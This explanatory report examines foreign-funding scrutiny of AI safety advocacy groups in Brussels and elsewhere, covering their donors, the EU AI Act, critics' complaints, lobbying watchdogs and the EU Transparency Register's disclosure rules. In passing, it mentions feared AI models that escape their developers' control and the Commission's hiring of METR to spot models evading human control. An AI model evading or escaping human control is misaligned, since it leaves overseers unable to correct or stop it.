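# Foreign-Funding Scrutiny of AI Policy Advocacy in Brussels, India and Other Jurisdictions

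## What is foreign-funding scrutiny, and why does AI safety advocacy attract it?

Foreign-funding scrutiny means questioning an advocacy group because its money comes from another country. Journalists do it when they trace a think tank's grants, and legislators do it when they ask who pays a witness. Governments go further by passing laws that require such groups to register, carry a label or ask permission before they take money from abroad. This scrutiny predates AI policy advocacy. Congress passed the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) in 1938, when it was worried about Nazi propaganda, and India has restricted foreign donations since 1976.

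AI safety advocacy is a newer target of this scrutiny. Its advocates try to persuade governments to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, such as models that help attackers break into computer networks or models that escape their developers' control. They attract scrutiny because a handful of donors, the biggest of whom made their money in technology, supply most of the funding, and because much of the lobbying takes place in countries where those donors don't live or vote.

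### What the groups do abroad

Most AI safety advocacy is ordinary policy work. Staff read draft laws, propose amendments, brief officials and write to newspapers. American money can pay for European lobbyists to do this work. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit founded in 2014, runs a website explaining the EU's AI law and publishes a newsletter about it every two weeks. The site's *About us* statement, written before the law was adopted, listed a policy director who had been a Dutch diplomat, and a researcher with an Estonian degree who had worked on trustworthy AI for the European Commission.

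A letter from November 2026 is one example of what they ask for. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three groups active in European AI policy, wrote to the European Council, where the EU's heads of government meet. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), which FLI publishes, the signatories wanted full enforcement of the rules on the most capable models, including through fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check what developers declare about themselves, and to back an international Technology Stability Board that Canada has proposed.

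The law in question, the EU AI Act of 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and a class of high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. A separate part covers general-purpose models, the large systems behind products like ChatGPT, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". Legislators added this part during negotiations over the Commission's 2021 draft. It drew safety groups to Brussels because it covers the models they fear most and binds American developers who sell in Europe. The Commission has been able to enforce this part since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The evaluation unit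 had only 36 staff, however, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and by November the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028.

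### Where the money comes from

The largest donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* reports that they have given more than $5 billion so far and that their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff of its own. Staff at Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, choose the grants. The organisation has funded AI safety since 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

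The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who give or seek grants, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, and that all the other funders in its table gave roughly $150 million combined. These are best guesses from public data, and some money is counted twice because one funder passed it to another. The totals also include laboratory research, and Coefficient Giving puts its technical safety grants alone at $157 million. The table is therefore a poor guide to spending on lobbying, but no plausible correction would change Coefficient Giving's position as the largest AI safety funder.

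Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian engineer who helped build Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). He has directed about $150 million to more than 300 projects this way, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list*. The fund's 2025 round recommended $34.33 million, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) assigns about $29 million of that to AI. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $311,000 for SaferAI in Paris, $400,000 for the Simon Institute in Geneva, $336,000 for The Future Society and $756,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, though most of the Centre's sum is conditional on gifts from others. It also lists groups in Singapore and Kenya. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, so he has had a stake in companies that his grantees want governments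 to regulate.

The third fortune belongs to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and most of the money reached the field in a single gift. In 2021 he gave FLI cryptocurrency that InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* values at $665.8 million, though selling so large a holding of a volatile token may raise much less. FLI treats part of the gift as an endowment and uses it to fund itself. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants, so it is both an advocate and an intermediary funder (a body that stands between the original donor and the group that spends the money). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* statement, the gift came without conditions and Buterin has no role in FLI's decisions. Tallinn, who has also donated, has a role in those decisions as one of FLI's five directors.

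This dependence arises partly because such groups turn down other funding. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) accepts no money from AI companies or from any government, foreign or domestic. That policy reduces suspicion that it works for either, but it also rules out many of the institutions that might otherwise fund work on technology policy. Small donors have not made up the difference. In 2024, FLI received $85,000 from individual and new donors and spent about $17 million.

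Coefficient's more general explanation is that companies get the rewards of faster AI immediately, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall largely on other people, so neither markets nor governments pay enough for safety. This is a funder arguing for its own importance, but it is a reasonable account of why the money would be philanthropic. It does not explain why so much of the money comes from one household. That is better explained by timing, because very few other philanthropists took the subject seriously when Coefficient began.

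This pattern may weaken. The *AI safety funder bulletin* projects that funding through Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, will rise from $60 million in 2025 to $350 million in 2026, and that funding from the OpenAI Foundation will rise from nothing to $250 million. Because the foundation's wealth is a large stake in OpenAI, its grants are unlikely to satisfy critics. Europe already has a different model. The European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2025* lists 17 funding partners behind grants to 60 organisations in 27 countries, though more than half of the fund's grantees work on social and environmental justice rather than catastrophic risk.

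### Three kinds of rule

Governments have three main instruments for regulating foreign money in politics. A disclosure register is a public list on which lobbyists state who they are and who funds them. A foreign-agent law requires people to register as foreign agents if they act for a foreign source or, in some countries, merely take its money. A permission regime bars organisations from taking foreign money without the state's consent.

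| | Disclosure register | Foreign-agent law | Permission regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | EU Transparency Register | FARA in the United States; Georgia's law of 2024 | India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act (FCRA) |
| What triggers it | Lobbying, whoever pays for it | Political work for a foreign principal, or simply foreign income above a threshold | Foreign money, for almost any purpose |
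| What it demands | A public entry with interests, budget and main funders | Registration under the label, and reports on money and activities | Approval before the money arrives, and reports on its use |
| Penalty | Removal from the list and loss of access to officials | Fines; under FARA, also prison for wilful breach | Loss of the licence, and prosecution |

To illustrate the differences, suppose a foundation in California offers €300,000 to a local institute that writes about AI policy. The institute has a budget of €1 million, so the grant would be 30% of its income.

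If the institute is in Brussels, it can receive the foundation's money immediately, without official approval. If it lobbies and is on the EU register, its entry must name the foundation, because non-commercial registrants must name any contributor who supplies more than 10% of their budget and more than €10,000. The entry need not name the person whose fortune funds the foundation. If the institute omits the foundation, it risks removal from the register, and its staff would then lose their meetings with commissioners, but they would not face a fine or court proceedings.

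Now suppose that the institute's country has a law on the American model. Whether the institute has to register would depend much more on the grant letter than on the size of the grant. If the foundation gives general support and lets the institute form its own views, the institute probably has nothing to register. If the foundation uses the letter to tell the institute to press parliament for a particular amendment and come back for instructions, the institute is acting for a foreign principal and must register or risk prosecution. Georgia's 2024 law instead required a group that received more than 20% of its annual income from abroad to register as one that pursued the interests of a foreign power. At 30%, the institute would have to register even if it had spent the whole grant on a summer school and never spoken to a politician.

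In India, an institute without FCRA registration could not receive the €300,000 from California until the Home Ministry either registered it or gave it prior permission to accept this one grant. A refusal would block the grant, and accepting the money without approval would be an offence, however harmless the research and however openly the institute had named the donor. Delay could also defeat the grant's purpose. An institute that wants to comment on a bill needs its researchers before the vote, so approval that comes a year later is too late.

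### Four complaints that critics run together

Critics of AI safety funding often make a single charge, something like "foreign billionaires secretly buying our laws". That charge combines at least three complaints, and critics often add a fourth. Each complaint depends on a different fact, so a critic can be right about one and wrong about another.

The objection to foreign money is based on self-government. A donor in California who pays for lobbying in Brussels will not live in the Union that the law governs and cannot vote out the people who pass it. That is a real concern, but it is not always clear which money counts as foreign. Jaan Tallinn comes from an EU member state and has served on the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, according to SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn* biography. His grant to a group in Paris is foreign to France but not to the Union. The companies with the most to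 lose from the rules, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are also American, so anyone who objects to foreign money as such has to object to their lobbying too.

Critics of billionaire funding worry that a few donors may decide which risks get attention and which experts get a salary. They would have the same complaint about a German heir who paid for an institute in Berlin. The figures for AI safety support this complaint better than any of the others. SFF used twelve outside evaluators in 2025, but Tallinn could still adjust the final amounts. The field is also small, so the same people often hold several roles. One of those evaluators, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, now chairs the Scientific Panel set up under the AI Act. Both roles are public and are not evidence of improper influence, but they show how closely the donors' advisers and the regulator's advisers are connected.

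The funders' record on secrecy is mixed. Coefficient publishes a database of grants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists most of its recommendations, and FLI names its largest donor. Yet the *AI safety funder bulletin* counts only Coefficient's public grants and had no figure for the non-public ones. Intermediaries make money harder to trace even when nobody means to hide it. Tallinn's $565,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, goes first to a charity called Founders Pledge, Inc. A reader who had only the think tank's accounts might find the charity's name and miss Tallinn, the ultimate donor. SFF publishes the whole chain in this case, but a donor who wanted to stay hidden could use the same route and publish nothing.

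The most serious complaint is that the money serves a foreign state. Supporting it takes a different kind of evidence, such as payments or instructions from a government, and a private donor's nationality is evidence of neither. The three main fortunes funding this advocacy are all private, and FLI refuses money from any government, including that of the United States. Some laws nevertheless require a group to sign a form that contains the accusation. Georgia's 2024 law counted foreign foundations as foreign powers, so a private gift was enough for a group to be labelled as serving one.

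The instruments address some of these complaints better than others. A disclosure register deals with secrecy and leaves the other three to public debate. A permission regime can block a modest, fully documented gift from a foreign charity while placing no limit on what a domestic billionaire spends.

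## What have journalists and watchdogs said about American-funded AI safety groups in Brussels?

European critics of AI safety groups have written a few news articles, one funder's review and several essays. Most object to the groups' ideas and connections, and few have traced any money. The watchdogs that trace lobbying money in Brussels have concentrated on technology companies, which spend far more.

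### From "Musk-backed" lobbyists to the AI Office

Coverage began in 2022, when Politico Europe published an article about FLI, a "Musk-backed" group lobbying on the AI Act to save humanity from killer robots. According to NEWS.am's retelling of the article, FLI had opened its Brussels office in mid-2021, as talks on the Commission's draft began, and had a team of three. Politico nevertheless reported that FLI had influenced some of the most disputed parts of the law, and that Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to it.

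Many of those arguments concerned general-purpose models. The Commission's 2021 draft attached duties to particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and a company selling a general-purpose model could say it intended none of them. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Act Trilogues* (2023) asked legislators to close that gap, so that some of the world's richest companies could not escape the law by declaring their systems unsuitable for high-risk uses. FLI also wanted to widen the draft's ban on manipulative AI, which covered only "subliminal" methods. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the MEPs leading Parliament's work on the law, was also pushing for a wider ban.

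Kai Zenner, an adviser to the centre-right MEP Axel Voss, told Politico that FLI's staff were pragmatic and had legal and technical expertise, though they sometimes worried too much about the technology. The article named two weaknesses. Legislators might be nervous about talking to a group whose best-known patron, Elon Musk, had just bought Twitter and begun mass layoffs. FLI also had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and has led many followers to work on the risk of human extinction. Both are reasons to ask questions about FLI, but neither is an accusation of misconduct.

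In March 2023 FLI coordinated an open letter calling for a moratorium on new, more powerful language models. Three months later a rival funder, the European AI & Society Fund, was harsher in *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023). It complained that FLI presented itself as a civil society organisation and that policymakers would mistake its position for the "civil society view". The Fund feared that its own grantees, who work on fundamental rights and social justice, would then go unheard. It also blamed "a flood of Silicon Valley money into effective altruism" for helping to drive the debate about existential risk. The Fund was not neutral, since its grantees wanted the same officials' attention and many of them expected to cut back or stop their AI work without further grants. Its complaint is still plausible, because an official who sets aside one meeting for civil society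 may well give it to whichever group is most in the news.

Politico turned to Washington in October 2023, and this time it traced the funding. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon then paid the salaries of AI specialists in Senate offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy also gave more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation in 2023 and had earlier given $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. No journalist appears to have documented a comparable network of paid staff inside the EU institutions.

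In Brussels, critics turned to the philosophy behind the funding. *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, attacked longtermism, the view that influencing the far future should be today's overriding priority. CEPS concluded with relief that this view had not swayed the legislators who wrote the AI Act. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), Müller and Spielkamp of the digital-rights group AlgorithmWatch wrote that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources", and named FLI and Open Philanthropy as influential organisations in AI policy. To show that effective altruist people and money were spreading into politics, they cited Politico's American coverage, a newspaper column and the European AI & Society Fund's review. Their one detailed case was a fellow in a US senator's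 office. Their paper is not fully separate evidence about Brussels, because it relies partly on older reports.

The most direct claim about the EU's own officials came from MLex, a regulatory news service, on 25 March 2026. In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that many officials in the safety unit of the Commission's AI Office have links to effective altruism and that the movement's concern with catastrophe is increasingly influential there. This doesn't necessarily contradict what CEPS wrote two years earlier, because CEPS was judging how the law was drafted, while Bertuzzi was judging its enforcement.

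The importance of Bertuzzi's claim depends on what the links are. A recent salary from a group that lobbies the AI Office would be a conflict of interest, but membership of a student society ten years ago would not. The law also explains some of the emphasis on "systemic risk", because it gives the Commission special powers over models that pose it. Anyone hiring people to use those powers will find that effective altruists have studied the subject for years. Still, if most of the office's safety staff learned to rank risks in the same circles, they may miss the same things.

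The office's outside contracts show a similar preference. The Irish Times' *'You should freak out'* (2026) reported that the Commission had hired METR, a Berkeley non-profit that studies whether AI could cause catastrophic harm, to help its regulators spot signs of models evading human control. The Commission also awarded contracts to EquiStamp, an American company, and Epoch AI, a research non-profit. European taxpayers are paying these specialists, several of them American, so the contracts are not a case of foreign donors paying for influence in Europe. A critic can still fairly ask whether the Commission takes its advice from too narrow a group.

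Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that the Trump administration had since attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Critics of the administration called this a distraction from growing public concern about AI risk.

### Extreme risks and present harms

The most common criticism is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harm AI already does. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico she feared that legislators would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said Congress has so little patience for technology policy that advocates may get only one chance, so it might not deal with both catastrophic risks and existing harms.

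That argument depends on attention being scarce, and it applies less well to Brussels, where legislators put job-sorting software and general-purpose models into the same law. Scholars known for their work on present harms agreed with FLI that the law should cover general-purpose models. Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West, Timnit Gebru and others argued for this in a brief published by the AI Now Institute, with more than 50 further signatories.

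FLI's lobbyists have replied to the charge directly. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on an effective altruist forum in January 2022, Brakel and Uuk said that they coordinated with other technology groups in Brussels. They had also backed a statement on bias and discrimination by European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups. Brakel thought that work on near-term and future risks could "go hand in hand". FLI's *Protect the EU AI Act* later gave a technical reason for this, arguing that if a model's training data is biased, products built on it will discriminate more, whatever their developers do. The pair's choice of forum, where they were also advertising a job, does support Politico's point about FLI's ties to effective altruism.

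The critics' best evidence is how the law changed afterwards. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a Brussels watchdog that investigates corporate lobbying, negotiators in December 2023 dropped most of the binding duties that Parliament had proposed for general-purpose models, including checks on fundamental rights. They left transparency rules for most models and heavier duties for those trained with the most computing power. Then in July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses. As a result, the Commission can already fine the developer of a very powerful model, but people rejected by a company's hiring software will not get the law's protection until December 2027. Rights groups had feared roughly this order of priorities. But Corporate Europe Observatory blamed the 2023 losses on Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the American technology companies, not on safety groups.

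Müller and Spielkamp argue that the conflict is about more than tactics. Longtermists multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the number of people it would affect, including everyone who might live in the future. That number is so large that even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any injury to people alive today. On this view, no amount of goodwill between campaigners would help, because anyone using this method will always put the risk of extinction ahead of present harms.

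This criticism has force against strict longtermism, but much less against someone who expects the danger soon. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, has said, "Even if you only care about current humans, the stakes are very high". CEPS's complaint that longtermists refuse to discount the future the way ordinary cost-benefit analysis does is also weaker against such a person. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a disaster 200 years away keeps about 0.3% of its weight, but one five years away keeps 86%. The real disagreement is then about how likely a catastrophe is in the next few years, which a theory about distant generations can't settle.

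Some critics go further and suspect a deliberate diversion by industry. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compared AI executives with tobacco companies. He noted that the Commission's 2021 papers did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI, that by September 2023 its president was repeating the industry's warning of extinction, and that none of the executives who called for a moratorium that spring stopped work. In February 2026, Arthur Mensch, co-founder of Mistral, which competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, similarly called the warnings from the heads of those two companies mostly a distraction. Both men were criticizing executives, and their argument doesn't transfer easily to FLI, which was asking for binding rules while the companies were lobbying against them.

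### Who gains from the rules

In Washington, where the dispute was about licensing, critics also suspected that safety rules would protect the largest AI companies. Raji argued that few firms could cope with a law requiring a licence to build advanced AI, so it would entrench the leaders, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Politico then listed Open Philanthropy's connections to both companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic in 2021. One of Open Philanthropy's programme officers sat on Anthropic's board, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president.

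Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that such rules would put costs specifically on companies with vast resources and spare smaller developers, whose systems are less dangerous. Moskovitz said that any return on his Anthropic shares would go to his philanthropy. That promise addresses suspicions of personal greed, but not the worry that a network of friends, spouses and former colleagues may trust one company more than it should.

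In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed to exempt foundation models, the large models on which other products run, from the EU's AI Act and to rely on voluntary codes instead. Cédric O, who had called for more regulation the year before as France's secretary of state for digital affairs, lobbied for this on behalf of Mistral, in which he held shares. He had also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies said the law would jeopardise the continent's "competitiveness and technological sovereignty".

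Safety groups answered that the exemption would favour the largest companies. They argued that if a model's developer had no duties, small firms building products on the model would have to deal with faults they could not see or repair. FLI noted that the European Digital SME Alliance had raised this problem on behalf of 45,000 enterprises. ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* made the same argument and now lists the exemption's defeat among its achievements. Corporate Europe Observatory called the December 2023 deal a major victory for Big Tech. Both descriptions are partly right, because in that deal negotiators rejected the exemption but removed many of the duties it would have covered.

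The companies' own behaviour is the best evidence against the charge that the rules protected Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The chief executives of all three travelled to Europe to lobby while Parliament was trying to impose the rules. When Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the only system in the world above the threshold for the heavier duties. Mensch, whose company the rules supposedly hurt, said the final law was "perfectly manageable for us".

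Mistral's position as the European underdog also became harder to defend in February 2024, when it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which was investing €15 million. Green MEPs then asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The charge about incumbents may still prove right, because a European company that grows past the threshold will face the same paperwork as Google with a much smaller legal department.

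### Donors and the agenda

Most of the evidence for the charge that unelected donors set the agenda comes from the United States. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that paying congressional fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide where the fellows came from. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest.

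Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme had no policy goals and did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk. Politico found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document which said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that candidates need not hold any particular worldview. Zwetsloot's denial may well be true of Horizon's later practice, but the document shows that the programme's founders were at least looking for people who shared their concerns.

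In Politico's follow-up, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a researcher in Washington said that constant repetition was pushing policymakers to focus on existential risk, often on little evidence. The researcher asked for anonymity for fear of losing funding, which suggests that donors can make people careful about what they say without giving any orders.

Müller and Spielkamp drew an analogy for Brussels, asking readers to imagine a foundation placing an adviser with an MEP who then goes on to lead Parliament's work on AI. That would be serious, but they did not name a case in which it had happened. The European AI & Society Fund said more generally that new technology fortunes tend to come with more direction from the founder and fewer checks on spending.

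FLI says no donor influences its positions except Jaan Tallinn, who sits on its board. A critic could accept this and still object to the funding, as the Dutch research group SOMO did in *Innovation or irrelevance*, a study of technology lobbying that covered think tanks funded by Apple, Google and others. SOMO argued that each think tank may sincerely believe its own analysis, but that the companies pay for it because it generally supports their position. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, one of those think tanks, called this kind of criticism "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense". Wealthy donors to AI safety also pick people who already agree with them, although SOMO's case depends partly on the money coming from businesses with profits at stake.

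Both camps also receive American money. The European AI & Society Fund reported in 2023 that its grantees relied heavily on the Open Society Foundations, Bosch and Luminate, especially for core funding. George Soros, an American financier, founded the Open Society Foundations, and eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up Luminate with his wife. Any objection to FLI's view of the AI Act because American billionaires fund it would also apply to many of FLI's European critics.

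### Whether "American billionaire" describes FLI's donors

"Musk-backed" was a fair description of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in its early years, but it describes the institute's finances since 2021 poorly. Musk paid for what FLI calls the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety, soon after FLI was founded in 2014. A gift that Vitalik Buterin made in 2021 still pays for most of its work. In 2023, the European AI & Society Fund stated that Musk's foundation "largely funded" FLI, which is hard to reconcile with FLI's description of Buterin as its largest donor by far.

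Buterin was born in Russia and grew up in Canada. Tallinn is Estonian and so a citizen of the EU, whose law FLI was trying to change. FLI is an American organisation, so "American lobby group" is accurate. "American billionaire" fits the funders of Coefficient Giving's grantees much better, because Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who supply most of Coefficient Giving's money, are American billionaires.

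Unlike the think tanks in SOMO's study, FLI refuses money from technology companies, but it does not rule out money from people who, like Tallinn, have profited from investing in such companies.

Buterin distanced himself from FLI's political turn in a statement in March 2026. This is evidence against the claim that a billionaire is directing his lobbyists, since FLI had evidently taken a course its biggest donor didn't want. But it also raises a concern about accountability. Because Buterin gave the money unconditionally and FLI keeps part of it as an endowment, FLI can go on campaigning without his approval and, unlike an organisation that depends on annual donations, has little need to persuade anyone else.

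### What the lobbying watchdogs have investigated

In its repeated criticism of AI lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory has targeted companies. Its *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, published in February 2023, used internal documents to describe how American technology firms had lobbied on the AI Act through direct pressure, covert groups and experts they paid, with the US government joining in at the end. Vranken's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, published that November, reported that corporate interests accounted for 66% of MEPs' meetings on AI so far that year and 86% of those held by senior Commission officials. The organisation later put the Commission figure for the whole of 2023 at 78%.

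*Coded for Privileged Access*, a later investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, published in 2025, similarly argued that technology companies had weakened the code of practice setting out the duties of general-purpose model developers. In October 2026 the two organisations turned to data protection with *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026), which described a huge corporate lobbying campaign supported by Germany and Ireland.

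Corporate Europe Observatory appears to have published no comparable report on AI safety groups. Its AI Act reports therefore can't be cited as evidence against FLI, but the lack of a report doesn't clear these groups, because a corporate watchdog has little reason to investigate charities. Both the watchdog and FLI wanted binding duties for general-purpose models, although the watchdog was mainly concerned with bias and fundamental rights.

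*Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the technology industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* put the 2023 figure at €113 million and the number of full-time technology lobbyists at 890.

A newer total, from June 2026, is €73 million. AFP's *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* explained that the watchdogs this time counted only companies and associations that declare at least €1 million each, so the lower total doesn't mean that spending has halved. Pisonero Hernández reported that technology lobbying spending, by this measure, had risen by nearly 60% since 2020, and that Meta spent the most at €10 million, followed by Amazon with €9 million and Apple with €8 million.

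No one has published an equivalent total for safety groups, but some of their budgets allow a rough comparison. FLI spent $19.5 million (about €17 million) on its own work worldwide in 2025, excluding grants to others. That is less than a quarter of the technology companies' €73 million, and FLI did not spend all of it in Brussels. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a combined $647,000 for SaferAI and The Future Society in 2025, less than 1% of the companies' total.

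The companies also have far more access. Andersen (2026), in *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU*, reported a Financial Times comparison of the lobbying register with published meeting records. Since the 2024 European election, Google and its subsidiaries had held 302 meetings with EU decision-makers, Apple 257 and Amazon 239, each more than any single European company.

Spending and meetings are imperfect measures of influence, though. According to Politico's 2022 article, FLI had three people in Brussels at the time, but both its admirers and its critics thought it was getting results.

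## What does the EU lobbying register reveal about who pays, and what does it leave out?

The EU has a public register in which lobby groups must name their largest donors, but few of the critics in Brussels traced any money. The register clearly shows which organisations fund an AI safety group directly, but it is much less useful for finding out whose fortune the money came from, or even whether it is foreign.

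### Who has to register

The European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* covers anyone who tries to influence EU policy, legislation or decisions, including companies, charities, informal networks and individuals. Lobbying includes meeting officials, answering consultations, drafting amendments, running campaigns and publishing open letters. The same rules apply to Belgian and American charities.

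The agreement exempts experts who answer an official's specific request for data and contractors who submit work under a contract with the institutions, so METR's paid advice to the AI Office falls outside the register. It also exempts foreign embassies, but not foreign governments that work through a consultancy or an office without diplomatic status.

Registration is voluntary in law, because the agreement binds the three institutions and not the lobbyists. Each institution makes registration worthwhile by refusing some kinds of access to groups that haven't done it. Three officials who help to run the register, Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel (2025), in *Transparency in European Public Affairs*, explained what an unregistered group misses:

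- **Commission:** Commissioners, their close advisers and all managers may meet only registered lobbyists, and must publish minutes within two weeks. Organisations also need to register before they can join the Commission's expert groups.
- **Council:** Unregistered lobbyists can't meet the Secretary-General or the directors-general, attend thematic briefings or speak at public events.
- **Parliament:** Unregistered lobbyists can't get an access pass, speak at a hearing, co-host an event on the premises or meet Parliament's managers.

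The register has large gaps. Parliament recommends, but does not require, that MEPs meet only registered lobbyists, although MEPs must publish their scheduled meetings whoever the visitor is. The Commission likewise only urges its more junior staff, who do much of the drafting, to check whether a visitor has registered. National governments, which vote on EU laws in the Council, can choose whether to apply the register's conditions to their Brussels missions. When France, Germany and Italy proposed to exempt foundation models in 2023, someone could have lobbied all three governments in their own capitals without needing access to any EU building.

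### What a charity must disclose

A company or trade association estimates its annual spending on EU lobbying and reports it as a band. The top band is "€10 million or more", so the €10 million that watchdogs reported for Meta may be a minimum. A consultancy reports what each client, including any foreign government, pays it.

An organisation that represents no commercial interest instead states its total budget and its main types of funding, such as grants, donations or public money. It must also name each contributor above the 10% and €10,000 thresholds and give the amount.

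The 10% test measures how much a group depends on a donor, so it can miss very large gifts. A donor who gives €15,000 to a group with a budget of €100,000 must appear in the register, but one who gives €3 million to a group with a budget of €40 million does not have to. A group with ten equal donors could leave out all ten, because none supplies more than 10%.

Registrants don't have to give a contributor's country or say where the contributor got the money. India's 2026 rules, by contrast, call for information about the ultimate donor.

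Charities also no longer have to publish what they spend on lobbying. According to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), a page from an archive of the register, organisations that declare themselves non-commercial have been exempt since 20 September 2021. They still report how many people lobby for them and how much of their time it takes. Asking companies about spending and charities about income makes some sense, since the sources of Google's money, for example, are broadly known. But although readers can compare Google's lobbying spending with Meta's, they can't compare either with a charity's unless the charity volunteers a figure.

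The Good Lobby, a campaign group, complained in *The EU makes the Transparency Register mandatory but we expected better* that loopholes remained after five years of negotiation.

### Who checks the entries

A joint Secretariat, staffed by the transparency units of the three institutions, approves applications and monitors the register. According to Navarro and colleagues, it checked 3,536 new applications and 4,441 existing entries in 2024. By mid-November 2025, it had carried out more than 6,000 checks on new applications that year, but only about 1,800 on existing entries. The Secretariat can ask a group for supporting documents, but the agreement leaves the group responsible for the accuracy of what it publishes.

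The penalties are light. Suppose a group omits a donor who supplies a third of its budget, and a journalist complains with good evidence within a year. The Secretariat investigates and gives the group 20 working days to respond. If the group adds the donor within that time, the case closes and the group stays on the register.

A group that refuses to correct its entry can lose its registration. For a serious breach, the Secretariat can also bar it from registering again for 20 working days to two years and publish that decision. The group can ask the institutions' secretaries-general for a review, and then go to the Court of Justice or the European Ombudsman. Two years without access would be a heavy loss for a group whose work depends on meeting commissioners, even without a fine.

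### The Future Society's donors in 2023

The Future Society is an American charity that works on AI governance. As of September 2024, its register entry gave an address in Boston for both its head office and its EU office. It declared a budget of €1,990,992 for 2023 and named five contributors.

| Contributor | Amount | Share of budget | What the name tells a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALHAP Investments Limited | €750,000 | 37.7% | A company, with no owner or country |
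| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | €377,000 | 18.9% | A charity that manages other donors' money |
| Future of Life Institute | €365,000 | 18.3% | An intermediary funder |
| Laidir Foundation | €274,000 | 13.8% | A foundation, with no founder or country |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | €155,000 | 7.8% | A foundation named after the man whose fortune it holds |

These five supplied 96.5% of the budget, so The Future Society was open about its direct donors. It disclosed more than the rules required by naming the McGovern Foundation, which gave less than the disclosure threshold of about €199,000. The only individual identified on the list is McGovern, an American technology publisher who died in 2014. If The Future Society had disclosed only the minimum, its entry would not have identified any individual who had originally owned the money.

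FLI's share is fairly easy to trace through other records. Almost all of FLI's money at the time came from Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift, so its €365,000 contribution was very probably his. Three other contributors, whose names don't identify a person, gave about 70% of the budget, or €1.4 million.

The largest of them, DALHAP Investments, provided more than a third of the budget, but a reader can't tell from the entry whether that money came from inside the EU. The "Limited" in its name is a company label used in Britain, Ireland and many other places. Anyone who wants to object to the money because it is foreign would first have to find the company's owners in another record.

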